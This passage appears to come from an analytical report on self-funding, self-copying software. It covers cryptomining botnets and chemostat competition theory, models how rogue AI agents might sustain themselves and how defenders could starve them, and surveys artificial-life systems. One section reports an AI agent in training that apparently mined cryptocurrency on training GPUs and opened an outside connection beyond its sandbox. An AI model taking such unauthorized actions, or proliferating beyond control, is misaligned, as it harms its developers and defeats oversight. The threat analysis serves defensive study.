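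### Smominru: a miner that spread by itself

The Smominru botnet mined Monero on Windows computers. It broke into them with EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing that became public in 2017, so its operators did not need to buy infections. The security company Proofpoint reported in January 2018 that Smominru had infected more than 526,000 machines and mined about 8,900 coins, worth roughly $3 million. It was earning about $8,500 a day, or 1.6 cents per machine.

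This income had no direct effect on how fast the botnet spread. If Monero's price had halved, the operators would have earned half as much, but infected machines would have kept finding new victims at the same rate. Income could still affect the spread indirectly, because operators who stop making money may stop updating their attacks and paying for control servers.

Guardicore, another security company, reported that Smominru infected about 90,000 machines in August 2019 and that a quarter of its victims caught it again after removing it. These reinfections fit the SIS model, in which a cleaned machine can be infected again. Neither company's findings suggest that mining income paid for the new infections.

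### Mining on GPUs and in the cloud

Some recent cryptojackers look for fewer, more powerful machines. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign aimed at people likely to own fast graphics cards. The attackers created fake download sites for hardware-monitoring tools and other utilities, and got them to rank higher in search results. AI chatbots also seem to have recommended the sites in some cases. Microsoft had identified more than 150 malicious domains since March.

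The malware reports each computer's graphics card to the attackers' server and stops mining while the owner is using the computer. Pausing lowers daily income but makes the owner less likely to notice the miner. A miner that runs half the time earns more in total than one that runs constantly if it lasts more than twice as long. The malware also checks for missing startup entries and restores them, which should lower the removal rate further.

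The attackers also installed remote-access software, which they could later use to steal data or deploy ransomware, so a single infection could earn money in several ways. Microsoft does not say how many computers the attackers infected or how much they made, so its report is evidence of their strategy but not of how profitable it was.

People also hide mining code in AI applications shared online. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 43 applications containing such code, 42 of them on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some mined while the platform was still building the application, before checks on running programs could detect them. Another, on the platform Replicate, was advertised as an image enlarger and contained a miner set up for Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs. Replicate charges users for computing time, so anyone who ran the application would have paid for the mining.

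This count covers applications rather than infected machines or income. These miners didn't need to copy themselves, because the people who ran the applications supplied the computing power.

### Did the income buy new infections?

The botnets that paid for infections relied on people to spend the money. ZeroAccess's operators set the commissions and could stop paying them at any time. They could also cover the botnet's losses in a bad month, whereas a population with no outside funding has no one to do this. So whether a botnet like ZeroAccess persists depends on what its operators want as well as what its machines earn.

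FeodalCash, a mining botnet that started in May 2013, came closer to linking earnings and growth automatically. Huang and colleagues learned from leaked data that the botnet paid affiliates a share of what their machines earned instead of a fixed price per install. Each of its 238 affiliates had a separate wallet, so it could calculate their shares from the mining payments to each wallet. Nobody had to set aside money for growth, because every mining payment also rewarded an affiliate for spreading the malware.

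The arrangement also made growth depend on mining income. FeodalCash grew quickly to perhaps 62,500 machines after more affiliates joined in June, then declined as mining became harder. By November it had earned about $15,900 in total. Even if the affiliates had received all of it, they would have averaged only $67 each, which may be why the botnet did not keep growing. But the affiliates were people who chose to infect computers, so the software did not turn income into growth by itself.

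Other botnets spread automatically without their operators paying for it. NGRBot, a malware kit that could mine Bitcoin, copied itself to USB and network drives. Another mining botnet sent malicious links from a hijacked Skype account. Like Smominru, they combined mining with contact-driven spread, which could continue even if their operators kept all the income.

None of these studies describes malware that used its own earnings to buy more copies without a person deciding to. Such malware may still have existed, since researchers usually lose track of the money at an exchange. But operators had little reason to build it, because buying installs themselves took little effort and letting a program spend the money would have risked losing it.

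### The AI agent that mined during training

In March 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent had begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) said the agent had "started a side hustle". The reports were based on a few paragraphs in *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba describes building the agent, called ROME.

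The team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like mining, and some was an attempt to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside break-in. But the traffic kept returning, and its timing matched episodes when an agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

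In one case, the agent opened a connection that would let an outside computer control the server. The team also found cryptocurrency mining on GPUs meant for training. Neither was in the agent's instructions or necessary for its tasks.

This is good evidence that the agent's actions led to unauthorized mining, but not that the agent funded itself. The account includes no wallet, amount mined or earnings, and no report that the agent paid for anything or copied itself. The GPUs also belonged to the developers, so the mining took computing power away from the agent's training.

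It is unclear why the agent did this. The team calls the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but includes none of the agent's commands or reasoning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* goes further, explaining the mining as a way to earn a higher reward. It is also uncertain whether the agent was ROME, because the team describes the mining in a section on preparing training data and used other models for some of that work.

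A reply to a post by sfv on the forum LessWrong suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. An outside attacker would have had more use for the connection than an agent already running on the server. The matching times do not rule out a malicious package, because an agent that installed one would also have started the steps that led to the traffic.

A follow-up post on X in March 2026, which readers attributed to the Alibaba team, gave a third explanation: a model investigating unusual processor use had decided to simulate a miner as an example of a suspicious program. If so, the agent was not trying to make money. But the post said that everything had happened inside an isolated sandbox, whereas the paper describes activity outside the sandbox and a connection to an external address. Until the team publishes the logs, there is no way to tell which account is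 right.

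## What limits a population that buys its copies: lessons from the chemostat

In both the wallet model and EternalSeedBox's run with income, average income per copy doesn't depend on the number of copies. Agents in a real market would share a limited number of customers, so each new copy could leave less work for the others. Since 1950, microbiologists have used a vessel called a chemostat to study populations that share a limited supply of nutrients.

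### How a chemostat works

Novick and Szilard (1950), in *Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria*, describe a stirred tube of bacteria into which fresh liquid flows at a steady rate. An overflow lets out the same amount of liquid, along with the bacteria in it. The fresh liquid contains plenty of everything the bacteria need except one nutrient, which therefore limits their growth. Jacques Monod independently developed the same device in 1950.

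The dilution rate, D, is the share of the contents that the flow replaces per hour. It acts as the removal rate, since every cell in a stirred vessel is equally likely to leave. Let N be the number of cells per liter, R the concentration of the nutrient in the vessel, R_in its concentration in the fresh liquid and Q the amount that goes into each new cell. Then

dN/dt = [μ(R) − D]N

dR/dt = D(R_in − R) − Qμ(R)N

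The first equation is the birth-death equation, with the growth rate μ in place of b and D in place of δ. The second tracks the nutrient, which the flow brings in and carries out and the cells use up.

Monod showed that the growth of bacteria limited by one nutrient follows a simple curve:

μ(R) = μmax·R/(Ks + R)

Doubling the nutrient nearly doubles the growth rate when the nutrient is scarce, but growth levels off at a maximum rate, μmax, when it is plentiful. Ks is the nutrient concentration at which the cells grow at half that maximum rate.

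Chisholm, in *Introduction to Chemostat Theory*, sets growth equal to dilution and solves for the nutrient level at which the population holds steady. Ecologists call this level R*:

R* = Ks·D/(μmax − D)

Suppose μmax is 1 per hour and Ks is 2 milligrams per liter. R* is then 2 milligrams per liter at a dilution rate of 0.5 per hour, and 8 at a rate of 0.8. Fresh liquid with 5 milligrams per liter can sustain the cells at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Even at the full 5 milligrams per liter, the cells would grow at only 0.71 per hour, so at a dilution rate of 0.8 the population would halve about every eight hours, a decline biologists call washout. A richer supply would prevent it, but at a dilution rate of 1 or more no supply would be enough, because the cells can't grow faster than μmax.

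Novick and Szilard explain why the formula for R* does not include the supply. Enriching the incoming liquid raises the nutrient level in the vessel, so the bacteria grow faster. The extra bacteria then use more nutrient, which lowers the level until growth matches dilution again. The vessel ends up with more bacteria and the same nutrient level as before.

The number of cells does depend on the supply. It settles at

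N = (R_in − R*)/Q

In Novick and Szilard's experiments, each new bacterium took up about 2 × 10^−15 grams of the amino acid tryptophan. Liquid with 100 micrograms of tryptophan per liter could therefore support about 50 million bacteria per milliliter, and liquid with ten times as much could support about 500 million. In both cases less than 10 micrograms per liter was left over, so the bacteria in the larger population were no better fed.

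### Why the lowest R* wins

Suppose two species share a vessel with a dilution rate of 0.5. The thrifty species is the one in the example above, with an R* of 2. The fast species can grow at up to 2 per hour, but its Ks is 9, which gives it an R* of 3. Alone, the fast species lowers the nutrient to 3, and the thrifty species can still grow at that level. As the thrifty species multiplies, it lowers the nutrient to 2. The fast species then grows at only 0.36 per hour, too slowly to replace the cells it loses, and its numbers halve about every five hours.

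Under competitive exclusion, the species with the lowest R* on a single nutrient drives out all the others, provided that the supply is above its R*. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman proved this in 1977 for species that follow Monod's curve and have the same removal rate. According to Smith and Thieme's *Chemostats and Epidemics* (2013), Hsu extended the proof in 1978 to species with different removal rates. The extension matters for AI agents because defenders would try to remove some and leave others alone. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) states the rule for growth curves that need not follow Monod's formula. The ecologist David Tilman made R* the center of a broader theory of competition in 1982.

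The species that grows fastest when food is plentiful may not win. If the fresh liquid contains 20 milligrams of food per liter, the fast species initially produces 2.8 new cells for each one it loses, compared with 1.8 for the thrifty species. The fast species would lead at first but eventually die out. Smith and Thieme construct a general class of such cases, in which the species with the highest reproduction number at full supply loses to the species with the lowest break-even level.

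Removing cells faster can also change the winner. At a dilution rate of 0.8, the thrifty species has an R* of 8 and the fast species an R* of 6, so the fast species wins. The order switches at a rate of about 0.71. The thrifty species could still survive alone at 0.8, but cells are removed so quickly that its low maximum growth rate hurts it more than slow growth on scarce food hurts the fast species.

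Exclusion depends on some kind of loss. Without a loss term, neither competitor would disappear, according to course notes from Portland State University. A species that stopped growing would stay at the same number.

### Experiments with bacteria and algae

After Novick and Szilard had grown bacteria on scarce tryptophan in their chemostat for ten days, a mutant had replaced the original strain. It grew about five times as fast as the original when tryptophan was very scarce, but no faster when there was plenty. They had not set out to test competition, and they used the mutant in their later experiments so that the same takeover wouldn't disturb the results.

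In 1980, Hansen and Hubbell tested whether break-even levels predict which strain wins a competition. They measured how each of several bacterial strains grew on its own, calculated its break-even level (which they called J, the same quantity as R*), and then grew pairs of strains together with tryptophan as the limiting nutrient. The strain with the lower J won both in a pair that differed mainly in growth when tryptophan was scarce and in a pair that differed mainly in maximum growth rate. When the researchers used an antibiotic to slow one strain until the two J values were nearly equal, both strains survived for the rest of the experiment.

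The result is strong evidence because Hansen and Hubbell could predict each winner before growing the strains together. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports a similar success with two species of algae competing for silicate. From how each species grew at different temperatures, the researchers correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would win above it.

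The evidence that faster removal can reverse the winner is weaker. In *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition*, Winkler, Boets and colleagues (2017) studied two bacteria that feed on nitrite. *Nitrospira* grows well on very little nitrite, but its maximum growth rate is about 0.67 per day. *Nitrobacter* needs more nitrite but can reach about 1 per day. When they added *Nitrospira* to a reactor full of *Nitrobacter* at a dilution rate of about 0.6 per day, the balance between the two changed much as their simulation had predicted.

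In the simulation, *Nitrobacter* took about 100 hours to disappear at a dilution rate of 0.58 and more than 1,000 hours at 0.63. Above 0.64 *Nitrobacter* won, even though *Nitrospira* could have survived alone up to 0.67. Winkler and colleagues did not run the reactor in this narrow range, so they showed the reversal only by simulation. When competitors are closely matched, a losing population can therefore remain for many generations.

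### How competitors can coexist

Two species with exactly the same R* could share one nutrient, but if either had even a small advantage, it would eventually displace the other. Lasting coexistence usually requires that the species differ in what they depend on. Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019), in *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, found such a difference in North Sea plankton.

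They isolated the two species that had done best in a mixed sample, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*. *Cyanobium* had the lower R* for nitrogen, at 4.85 micromoles per liter compared with 5.43 for *Nannochloropsis*, and it won when nitrogen was scarce. Their R* values for phosphorus were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.22. When phosphorus was scarce, the species coexisted and reached the same balance whichever one started with 50 times the volume of the other.

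Burson and colleagues attribute the stable balance to light, because the two species absorb different colors. Light was therefore a second resource, and each species limited itself more than it limited the other. If the species had been equal competitors, their shares would have drifted at random. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but runs that started from opposite extremes agreed, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

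In Tilman's theory, two species can coexist on two nutrients if each has the lower R* for a different nutrient. Each species must also use relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth, or the balance will be unstable. *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures* (Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell, 1981) works out the possible outcomes when both microbes need both nutrients. A cell with plenty of phosphorus still can't grow without nitrogen. An AI agent likewise needs both income and computing power, but it can buy computing power with income.

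Coexistence is also easier without the mixing in a chemostat, where every cell is surrounded by the same liquid. Customers may stay with an agent they know, and agents that work in different languages may never compete for the same customers.

### Stored nutrient and savings

Monod's model assumes that cells grow at a rate set by the nutrient around them at that moment. Algae can take up nutrient and use it later, so Michael Droop proposed a model in which growth depends on q, the amount of nutrient inside the cell:

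μ(q) = μ̄(1 − Q0/q)

Growth stops when q falls to Q0, the minimum amount the cell needs to grow. μ̄ is the growth rate the cell would approach with an unlimited amount inside.

*The paradoxes hidden behind the Droop model highlighted by a metabolic approach* (Baroukh, Mairet and Bernard, 2022) fits this equation to the alga *Tisochrysis lutea*, with a μ̄ of 1.73 per day and a Q0 of 0.04 grams of nitrogen per gram of carbon. At a dilution rate of 0.5 per day, growth balances losses when q is about 0.056, or 40 per cent above the minimum. If the nitrogen supply then stopped, the algae could produce about 40 per cent more biomass before growth ended, because each division spreads the same nitrogen over more cells. EternalSeedBox similarly spread its first €10,000 over more and more nodes.

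Storing nutrient also has a drawback. Each cell that leaves the vessel takes its nutrient with it, including the part above the minimum, so the remaining cells have to take up more to replace it. Separate wallets have a similar drawback when a removed copy's savings disappear with it.

The comparison applies to the equations more than to the biology. Baroukh and colleagues dispute the common view that stored nitrogen drives growth. In their interpretation, the nitrogen-to-carbon ratio falls during starvation because the cells accumulate carbon. An agent's wallet, by contrast, does hold money that the agent can spend on its next copy.

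Species that store nutrient still compete for it. *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012) combines species that follow Droop's model, in which cells grow on stored nutrient, with others that grow directly on the nutrient around them. The outcome depends strongly on which species can subsist at the lowest nutrient concentration outside the cells.

### From nutrient to paid work

For self-funding agents, the resource pool, A, plays the role of the nutrient. It is the paid work or other source of income that all copies draw on and can use up. The following model is a new, unpublished extension of the wallet model, and its figures are illustrative.

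Suppose A is the number of open jobs and an agent's daily income follows the same curve as bacterial growth:

r = rmax·A/(h + A)

Here rmax is the most an agent can earn in a day, and h is the number of open jobs at which it earns half that. The curve can arise because an agent does one job at a time. Suppose each job pays $15 and takes four hours, so an agent that didn't have to search would earn $90 a day. With 1,000 jobs open, finding one takes another four hours, and with half as many open it takes twice as long. Then rmax is $90 and h is 1,000.

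The population holds steady when r equals the break-even income, c + δK, which covers an agent's running cost and its share of replacing lost copies. Solving for A gives the break-even resource level:

A* = h(c + δK)/(rmax − c − δK)

Using the earlier figures, an agent costs $30 a day to run and $900 to copy, and it lives 60 days on average. It must therefore earn $45 a day to break even, and A* is 1,000 jobs. At that level, an agent spends half its time searching and completes three jobs a day.

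If customers post 6,000 new jobs a day, worth $90,000, the population settles at 2,000 agents, each earning $45 a day. When there are fewer agents, unfilled jobs accumulate, incomes rise and the agents can afford more copies. When there are more, the backlog shrinks and the agents don't replace all their losses. Twice as much work would support 4,000 agents, but each would still earn $45 a day. An operator who wanted richer agents would have to stop them from spending their surplus on copies.

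These agents could run out of jobs, or they could compete by charging less. Either way, each copy would earn less as the population grew, until the population could no longer expand.

If customers withdraw a tenth of the open jobs each day, the number of open jobs can't exceed ten days' worth of new ones, even with no agents working. A market with fewer than 100 new jobs a day would therefore never reach the 1,000 open jobs the population needs, and the population would die out, as the bacteria did when the supply was below R*.

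If defenders doubled the removal rate, the break-even income would rise to $60 and A* to 2,000 jobs. The $90,000 of work would then support 1,500 agents instead of 2,000, a drop of only a quarter, because the surviving agents would find more work. But if copies lasted 15 days or less on average, the break-even income would be at least $90, which no agent could earn however many jobs were open.

Faster removal could also change which agents are left. A second type might earn up to $180 a day but need 5,000 open jobs to earn half that. At a break-even income of $45, its A* is about 1,670 jobs, more than the original type needs, so the original type excludes it. If defenders shorten the average life of both types from 60 to 20 days, the break-even income rises to $75. The original type then needs 5,000 jobs and the second type about 3,570, so the second type wins. A test of how much agents earn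 when work is plentiful would favor the second type in both cases, but would be right only when removal is faster.

### Would lawful AI services starve rogue agents?

Competitive exclusion suggests a hopeful argument about rogue agents, which are unauthorized, self-funding agents that defenders try to remove. Lawful AI services can do the same work without losing copies to removal. If they are cheaper to sustain, they should take so much of the work that rogue agents can't replace their losses.

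In the model, a lawful agent also costs $30 a day to run, but its δ is zero, so it breaks even at $30 a day. Its A* is 500 jobs, so lawful services can keep expanding after the number of open jobs falls below the 1,000 that rogue agents need. The lawful population settles at 3,000 agents. Any rogue agents still in the market then earn $30 a day too, which covers their running costs but leaves nothing for new copies, so their numbers halve every 42 days.

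Competition makes even weak enforcement effective. If defenders remove only one rogue agent in 600 each day, the work would support about 2,860 rogue agents in the absence of lawful rivals. Competition from lawful services eventually eliminates the rogue population, though it takes more than a year to halve. Some enforcement is still necessary, because if defenders removed no rogue agents, rogue agents and lawful services would both break even at $30 and the lawful services would have no advantage.

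A changing supply of work would not necessarily save the rogue agents. In the shared-fund model, a population grows at rate r/K − (c/K + δ), so running costs act like additional removals. Smith and Thieme prove that if competitors' uptake rates stay in fixed proportion as the resource varies, the competitor with the highest ratio of uptake to average losses wins, even when conditions fluctuate. Among agents that find work equally well, the winner is the type with the lowest c + δK. The proof doesn't cover sudden bankruptcies, which could eliminate either type in a long slump.

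The weakest assumption is that lawful services would accept an income of $30 a day, because they also have to pay taxes, follow regulations and earn a return for their owners. If these obligations add $10 a day to their costs, the services stop expanding when agents earn $40, which is still too little for rogue agents. If the obligations add more than the $15 a day that rogue agents spend on replacing lost copies, the rogue agents have the lower break-even income and drive the lawful services out.

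Competition among lawful firms also helps keep rogue agents out. A single firm that controlled all the lawful agents would earn more by running fewer of them. For example, 1,200 agents earning $75 a day each could still complete all $90,000 of daily work, but about 5,000 jobs would be open at any time. A rogue agent could then also earn $75 a day and have plenty left over to buy copies. To keep rogue agents out, the firm would have to run so many more agents that it made much less money.

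### Crime and stolen computing power

Rogue agents could avoid competing with lawful services by doing work that those services refuse. If criminal customers offered $9,000 of such work a day, it would support 200 rogue agents at $45 a day each, however cheap lawful services became. EternalSeedBox's intended niche is similar, since it involves hosting content that other services won't, though that content isn't always criminal.

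In a criminal niche, self-funding agents still compete with people who already commit fraud and send spam, and who can use AI tools to do so more cheaply. These people also face arrests and takedowns, so they don't have the same advantage as lawful services. But a person who pays for an AI tool from other income can keep using it through periods when a self-funding agent would go bankrupt.

Defenders can also shrink the niche by reducing the amount of criminal work that pays. Halving it would cut the population from 200 to 100 agents, while removing rogue agents twice as fast would cut it only to 150. This comparison assumes that the two measures are equally difficult, which may not be true.

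Stolen computing power is a more serious problem for the argument because it lets a rogue agent compete for ordinary work. If the agent's running cost falls to zero and nothing else changes, it breaks even at $15 a day and its A* is 200 jobs, well below the 500 that lawful services need. Theft would probably also get its copies removed faster, but the rogue agent keeps its advantage as long as they last more than 30 days on average.

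Rogue agents on stolen computers might not take the whole market. If there were only enough stolen computing power for 500 of them, each doing $30 of work a day, they would take $15,000 of the daily work. The remaining $75,000 would support 2,500 lawful agents. Both types would persist because the rogue agents would be limited by the supply of stolen computers and the lawful ones by the supply of jobs.

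Rogue agents and lawful services could coexist even without theft if there were several kinds of paid work. A rogue agent that found one kind of work much faster than its rivals could have the lowest A* there, even though some of its copies are removed. But if lawful services have the lower A* in every market, they exclude the rogue agents from all of them.

### When computing power becomes more expensive

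The running cost has so far been fixed in the model, but agents buy their computing power from providers with a limited supply. If demand grows faster than supply, the price rises, and the agents may run short of money for computing power even when there is enough paid work.

Suppose the running cost starts at $30 a day and rises by $5 for every 1,000 agents, while K stays the same. The $90,000 of work then supports about 1,685 agents instead of 2,000. Each has to earn about $53 a day, including $38 for running costs. A few thousand agents would probably not raise prices this much in a large computing market, but the combined demand from all AI services could.

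If that wider demand raised the running cost to $50, rogue agents would break even at $65 and the work would support about 1,385 of them. At a running cost of $75, the break-even income would reach the $90 maximum, and no amount of work would sustain them. Specializing in crime would offer rogue agents little protection, because those that rent servers pay the market price whatever work they do. Lawful services could therefore price rogue agents out of the server market without competing for their customers, if those services could make better use of computing power and pay more for it.

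Rising prices can also lead providers that expect to sell more computing power to build more data centers, which may later lower the price and let the population of agents grow again. In a chemostat, nutrient flows in at a fixed rate, regardless of how much the bacteria consume.

A high price for computing power, by contrast, makes agents that steal it more competitive. If lawful agents pay $50 a day to run, they stop expanding when income falls to $50 a day. A rogue agent on a stolen computer can earn the same $50 without paying that price, so its copies need to last only 18 days on average to break even, instead of 30.

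## Programs that compete for processor time: Core War, Tierra and Avida

Programmers and biologists have built simulated worlds in which self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, much as bacteria in a chemostat compete for a nutrient. Researchers can follow every birth and death in these worlds and change the rules to see how the population responds.

One of the earliest of these programs came close to the purchase model. Frederick Stahl's program for the IBM 650, a 1950s computer, crawled through memory and consumed any nonzero data it found. When it had gathered enough of this "food", it made a copy of itself. In a letter that Dewdney quotes in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (1985), Stahl explains that copying sometimes introduced random changes. He gave up after a sterile mutant killed the only program that could still reproduce.

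### Core War

Dewdney introduced the game Core War in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Two players each write a program, called a warrior, in a simple language named Redcode. A simulator places both warriors in a circular memory of several thousand locations and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can kill its opponent by overwriting instructions the opponent needs. A warrior loses when it has nothing left that the simulator can run.

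A warrior called MICE won the first international tournament in 1986, against 30 other entries. It has eight instructions, and Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* (1987) explains how two of them make a copy. The first copies one instruction to a location more than 800 places away. The second reduces a counter by one and returns to the first, until the counter reaches zero. A third instruction then starts the new copy, while the old one begins making another.

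In one of the final battles, MICE faced CHANG1, which scattered zeros through memory and released small programs that overwrote whatever lay ahead of them. Many copies of MICE died. Some of these shut themselves down after detecting damage, which prevented CHANG1 from taking over their turns. MICE survived by making new copies, one of which landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it. The battle ended in a draw because some of CHANG1's small programs were still running when time ran out.

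The scarce resource in Core War is turns. In 1985 Dewdney considered giving every copy of a warrior a turn in each round, so that a side with three copies would run three instructions while a side with one ran one. He chose instead to alternate between the two sides and make each side's copies share its turns.

This choice determines how the population grows. Suppose making a copy takes τ turns. If N copies share one side's turns, each gets 1/N of them and produces 1/(τN) new copies per turn. With δ now measured per turn,

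dN/dt = 1/τ − δN

The population settles at 1/(τδ). MICE needs about 16 turns to copy its instructions and a few more to start the copy, so τ is roughly 20. The side gains one copy every 20 turns, however many it already has, and needs about 2,000 turns to reach 100 copies if none die. Under the other rule, the population would double about every 20 rounds and reach 100 in about 130 rounds.

Worms multiply more as programs would under the rule that Dewdney rejected, because each infected machine adds another processor. The rule he chose is closer to a market in which all copies share a limited amount of paid work.

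In 1989 Steen Rasmussen, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, put self-copying Redcode programs into a simulated computer to see whether they would evolve. The system became known as Coreworld. Adami recounts in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* (2002) that the programs overwrote their neighbors whenever they copied themselves, and the populations soon died out. Copying faster helped little because it also destroyed more copies.

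### Tierra: a population limited by memory

The biologist Thomas Ray solved this problem in Tierra by giving each program a block of memory that no other program could write to. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) calls the programs creatures and their shared memory, which holds 60,000 instructions, the soup. A creature reproduces by requesting a second block, copying its code there and releasing the copy as an independent creature.

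A part of the system called the slicer gives each creature a short period of processor time in turn. If all periods are the same length, small creatures have an advantage because they have less code to copy. Ray could also make each period proportional to the creature's size, which removed this advantage.

Another part, the reaper, starts killing creatures when the soup is about 80 per cent full. It keeps them in a queue and removes the one at the front. New creatures join at the back, and those that make errors move forward, so old and faulty creatures are most likely to die.

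Ray started each run with one creature, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It executed 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. The system ran about 400,000 instructions before the soup filled up with about 375 creatures and their unfinished offspring. At 813 instructions per copy, 400,000 instructions are enough for about 490 copies, so the figures fit the linear growth expected when copies share one processor.

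Once the soup was full, creatures typically reproduced once before they died, so their reproduction number was close to 1. It stayed there because the reaper killed creatures to make room for new ones. The removal rate therefore depended on the birth rate, whereas the two are separate in the worm and wallet models. The amount of memory set the total number of creatures, and competition determined which types survived.

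The processor time a program needed to copy itself often decided this competition. Under rules that favored small creatures, Ray tested a type with 79 instructions against one with 89. The larger type needed about 40 per cent more processor time than normal to reproduce, and it disappeared before the system had run a million instructions, as competitive exclusion would predict. Types with 79 and 80 instructions were so evenly matched that both survived.

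A population could also die out because its copies were faulty. Ray usually set the copying error rate at one changed bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. Each copy of an 80-instruction creature therefore had an average of 0.03 to 0.08 errors, compared with 0.4 to 1 for a 1,000-instruction creature. Two communities died out after their creatures had grown to roughly 1,000 instructions. Ray suggests that few of their offspring were accurate enough to keep reproducing.

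### The parasite that needed a host

Tierra's creatures couldn't write to each other's memory, but they could read and run each other's code. This allowed parasites to evolve, usually within the first few million instructions of a run.

The ancestor marks the parts of its code with short patterns and finds each part by searching for its pattern. A one-bit mutation can turn the pattern at the start of the copying code into the one that marks the end of the whole creature. A creature with this mutation calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45, so its offspring have no copying code of their own.

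When such a parasite tries to copy itself, the system searches nearby memory for the missing pattern. If it finds the pattern in another creature, the parasite runs that creature's copying code on the parasite's own processor time. The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite has less code to copy, so it can reproduce faster.

The system searches only 200 to 400 instructions away, so a parasite's success depends on how many hosts there are. Suppose hosts lie at random in the soup and the search covers 300 instructions in each direction, or 1 per cent of the soup. With H hosts, the chance that at least one is in range is about

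1 − e^(−H/100)

The chance that a parasite has a host in range is 98 per cent with 375 hosts, 39 per cent with 50 and 10 per cent with 10. If a parasite that always had a host in range would make two copies in its lifetime, the parasites would need about 69 hosts to hold steady. This number plays the same role as S*, the number of vulnerable machines that a worm needs. The real threshold could be lower, because parasites may be able to use a dead host's code, which stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

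Ray observed the effect this calculation suggests. When hosts became scarce, most parasites found no copying code. The failed searches counted as errors and moved the parasites towards the front of the reaper's queue. After many parasites died, the hosts recovered, and the cycle began again. Reproduction that depended on contact had evolved in a world where every creature also needed processor time and memory.

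Unlike a worm, the parasite doesn't take over its host, and several parasites can use the same host. Another type of creature, which Ray calls a hyperparasite, takes over parasites. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying code, that code replaces the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite uses its processor time to copy the hyperparasite.

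Hyperparasites could also reproduce on their own processor time, so they survived after driving the parasites extinct and losing their supply of stolen time. A worm that depended entirely on stolen computers could not survive losing them.

Some hosts became resistant to parasites. When Ray put the original parasite among hosts of one 79-instruction type, it reproduced for a while and then disappeared. A later parasite with 51 instructions could live with the same hosts, although 14 closely related parasite types that Ray tested could not. Resistance was somewhat like a software patch, except that it arose by mutation and spread only as the resistant hosts reproduced.

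Parasites also seemed to help more types of host survive. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes were left after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite's. Ray reports only one run of each kind, so the result is only suggestive.

### Avida: earning processor time

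In Tierra, creatures could not get extra processor time by doing useful work. Avida, which researchers at Caltech began developing in 1993, made this possible. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe programs, called organisms, that need one unit of energy to run each instruction. Organisms receive some energy from the system and can get more by performing logic functions on numbers it supplies.

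Each organism receives a basic allowance of processor time in proportion to its length, so longer organisms are not at a disadvantage. Adami describes runs that began with a 20-instruction ancestor that did nothing but copy itself. Some descendants grew to several hundred instructions and performed many of the rewarded functions. They had to evolve the code for each function from a single basic logic operation.

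The lab book for Avida-ED, a teaching version of Avida, defines an organism's fitness as the rate at which it acquires energy divided by the energy needed to produce an offspring. This corresponds to r/K in the wallet model, where the birth rate is (r − c)/K. Avida has no equivalent of the running cost c, so an organism that acquires little energy copies itself slowly but doesn't die for lack of it.

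Death usually comes from someone else's birth. In the resource experiments below, each newborn replaces an existing organism chosen at random, so the population stays the same size. If the average organism produces b̄ offspring per unit of time, every organism also has a removal rate of b̄. The number of organisms of type i then changes according to

dNᵢ/dt = (bᵢ − b̄)Nᵢ

A type's reproduction number is its birth rate divided by the average birth rate, bᵢ/b̄, so the type grows only if it copies itself faster than average. A new type that is 20 per cent faster has a reproduction number of 1.2 while it is rare. Once it has taken over, its own birth rate is the average, so its reproduction number is 1. Doubling every organism's processor time would double both births and deaths and give no type an advantage.

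### How many types can share the rewards?

In early Avida experiments, the reward for a function stayed the same however many organisms performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues used rewards that organisms could deplete in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), following earlier work by Cooper and Ofria. Each of nine logic functions had its own resource, which flowed in and out as in a chemostat.

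The population always had 3,000 organisms, all descended from an ancestor that could perform none of the functions. Chow and colleagues varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude and ran the experiment 25 times at each level. They counted species by grouping closely related organisms.

The number of species was highest when resources flowed in at an intermediate rate, though no run ended with more than six. When resources were very scarce, performing the functions took more processor time than it earned, and the dominant organisms relied on their basic allowance. At intermediate rates, a type that performed a neglected function could earn more processor time than its rivals, but its advantage shrank as it became common.

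The researchers examined one of these six-species communities in detail. Each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did, and each could grow back from small numbers. This is good evidence that the species were coexisting stably, since a species that was slowly being outcompeted could not have grown back.

At the highest inflow, the resources for the simplest functions could supply the whole population, so organisms gained nothing by specializing in harder functions. One species dominated because it copied itself fastest. EternalSeedBox's less cautious nodes likewise had more births while income was plentiful.

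However, the result at high inflow depends on the fixed population size. Bacteria in a chemostat would have multiplied and used up the richer supply, but Avida's population could not grow beyond 3,000, so the extra resources went unused. Self-funding agents would probably multiply like the bacteria until they had taken all the available work, unless a shortage of computing power limited their numbers first.

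Low inflow does not always reduce diversity either. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* used a later model and found about one type when resources were plentiful and more when they were scarce. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, diversity fell at low inflow partly because the basic allowance let organisms survive without using any of the nine resources. A self-funding agent has no such allowance unless a backer provides one.

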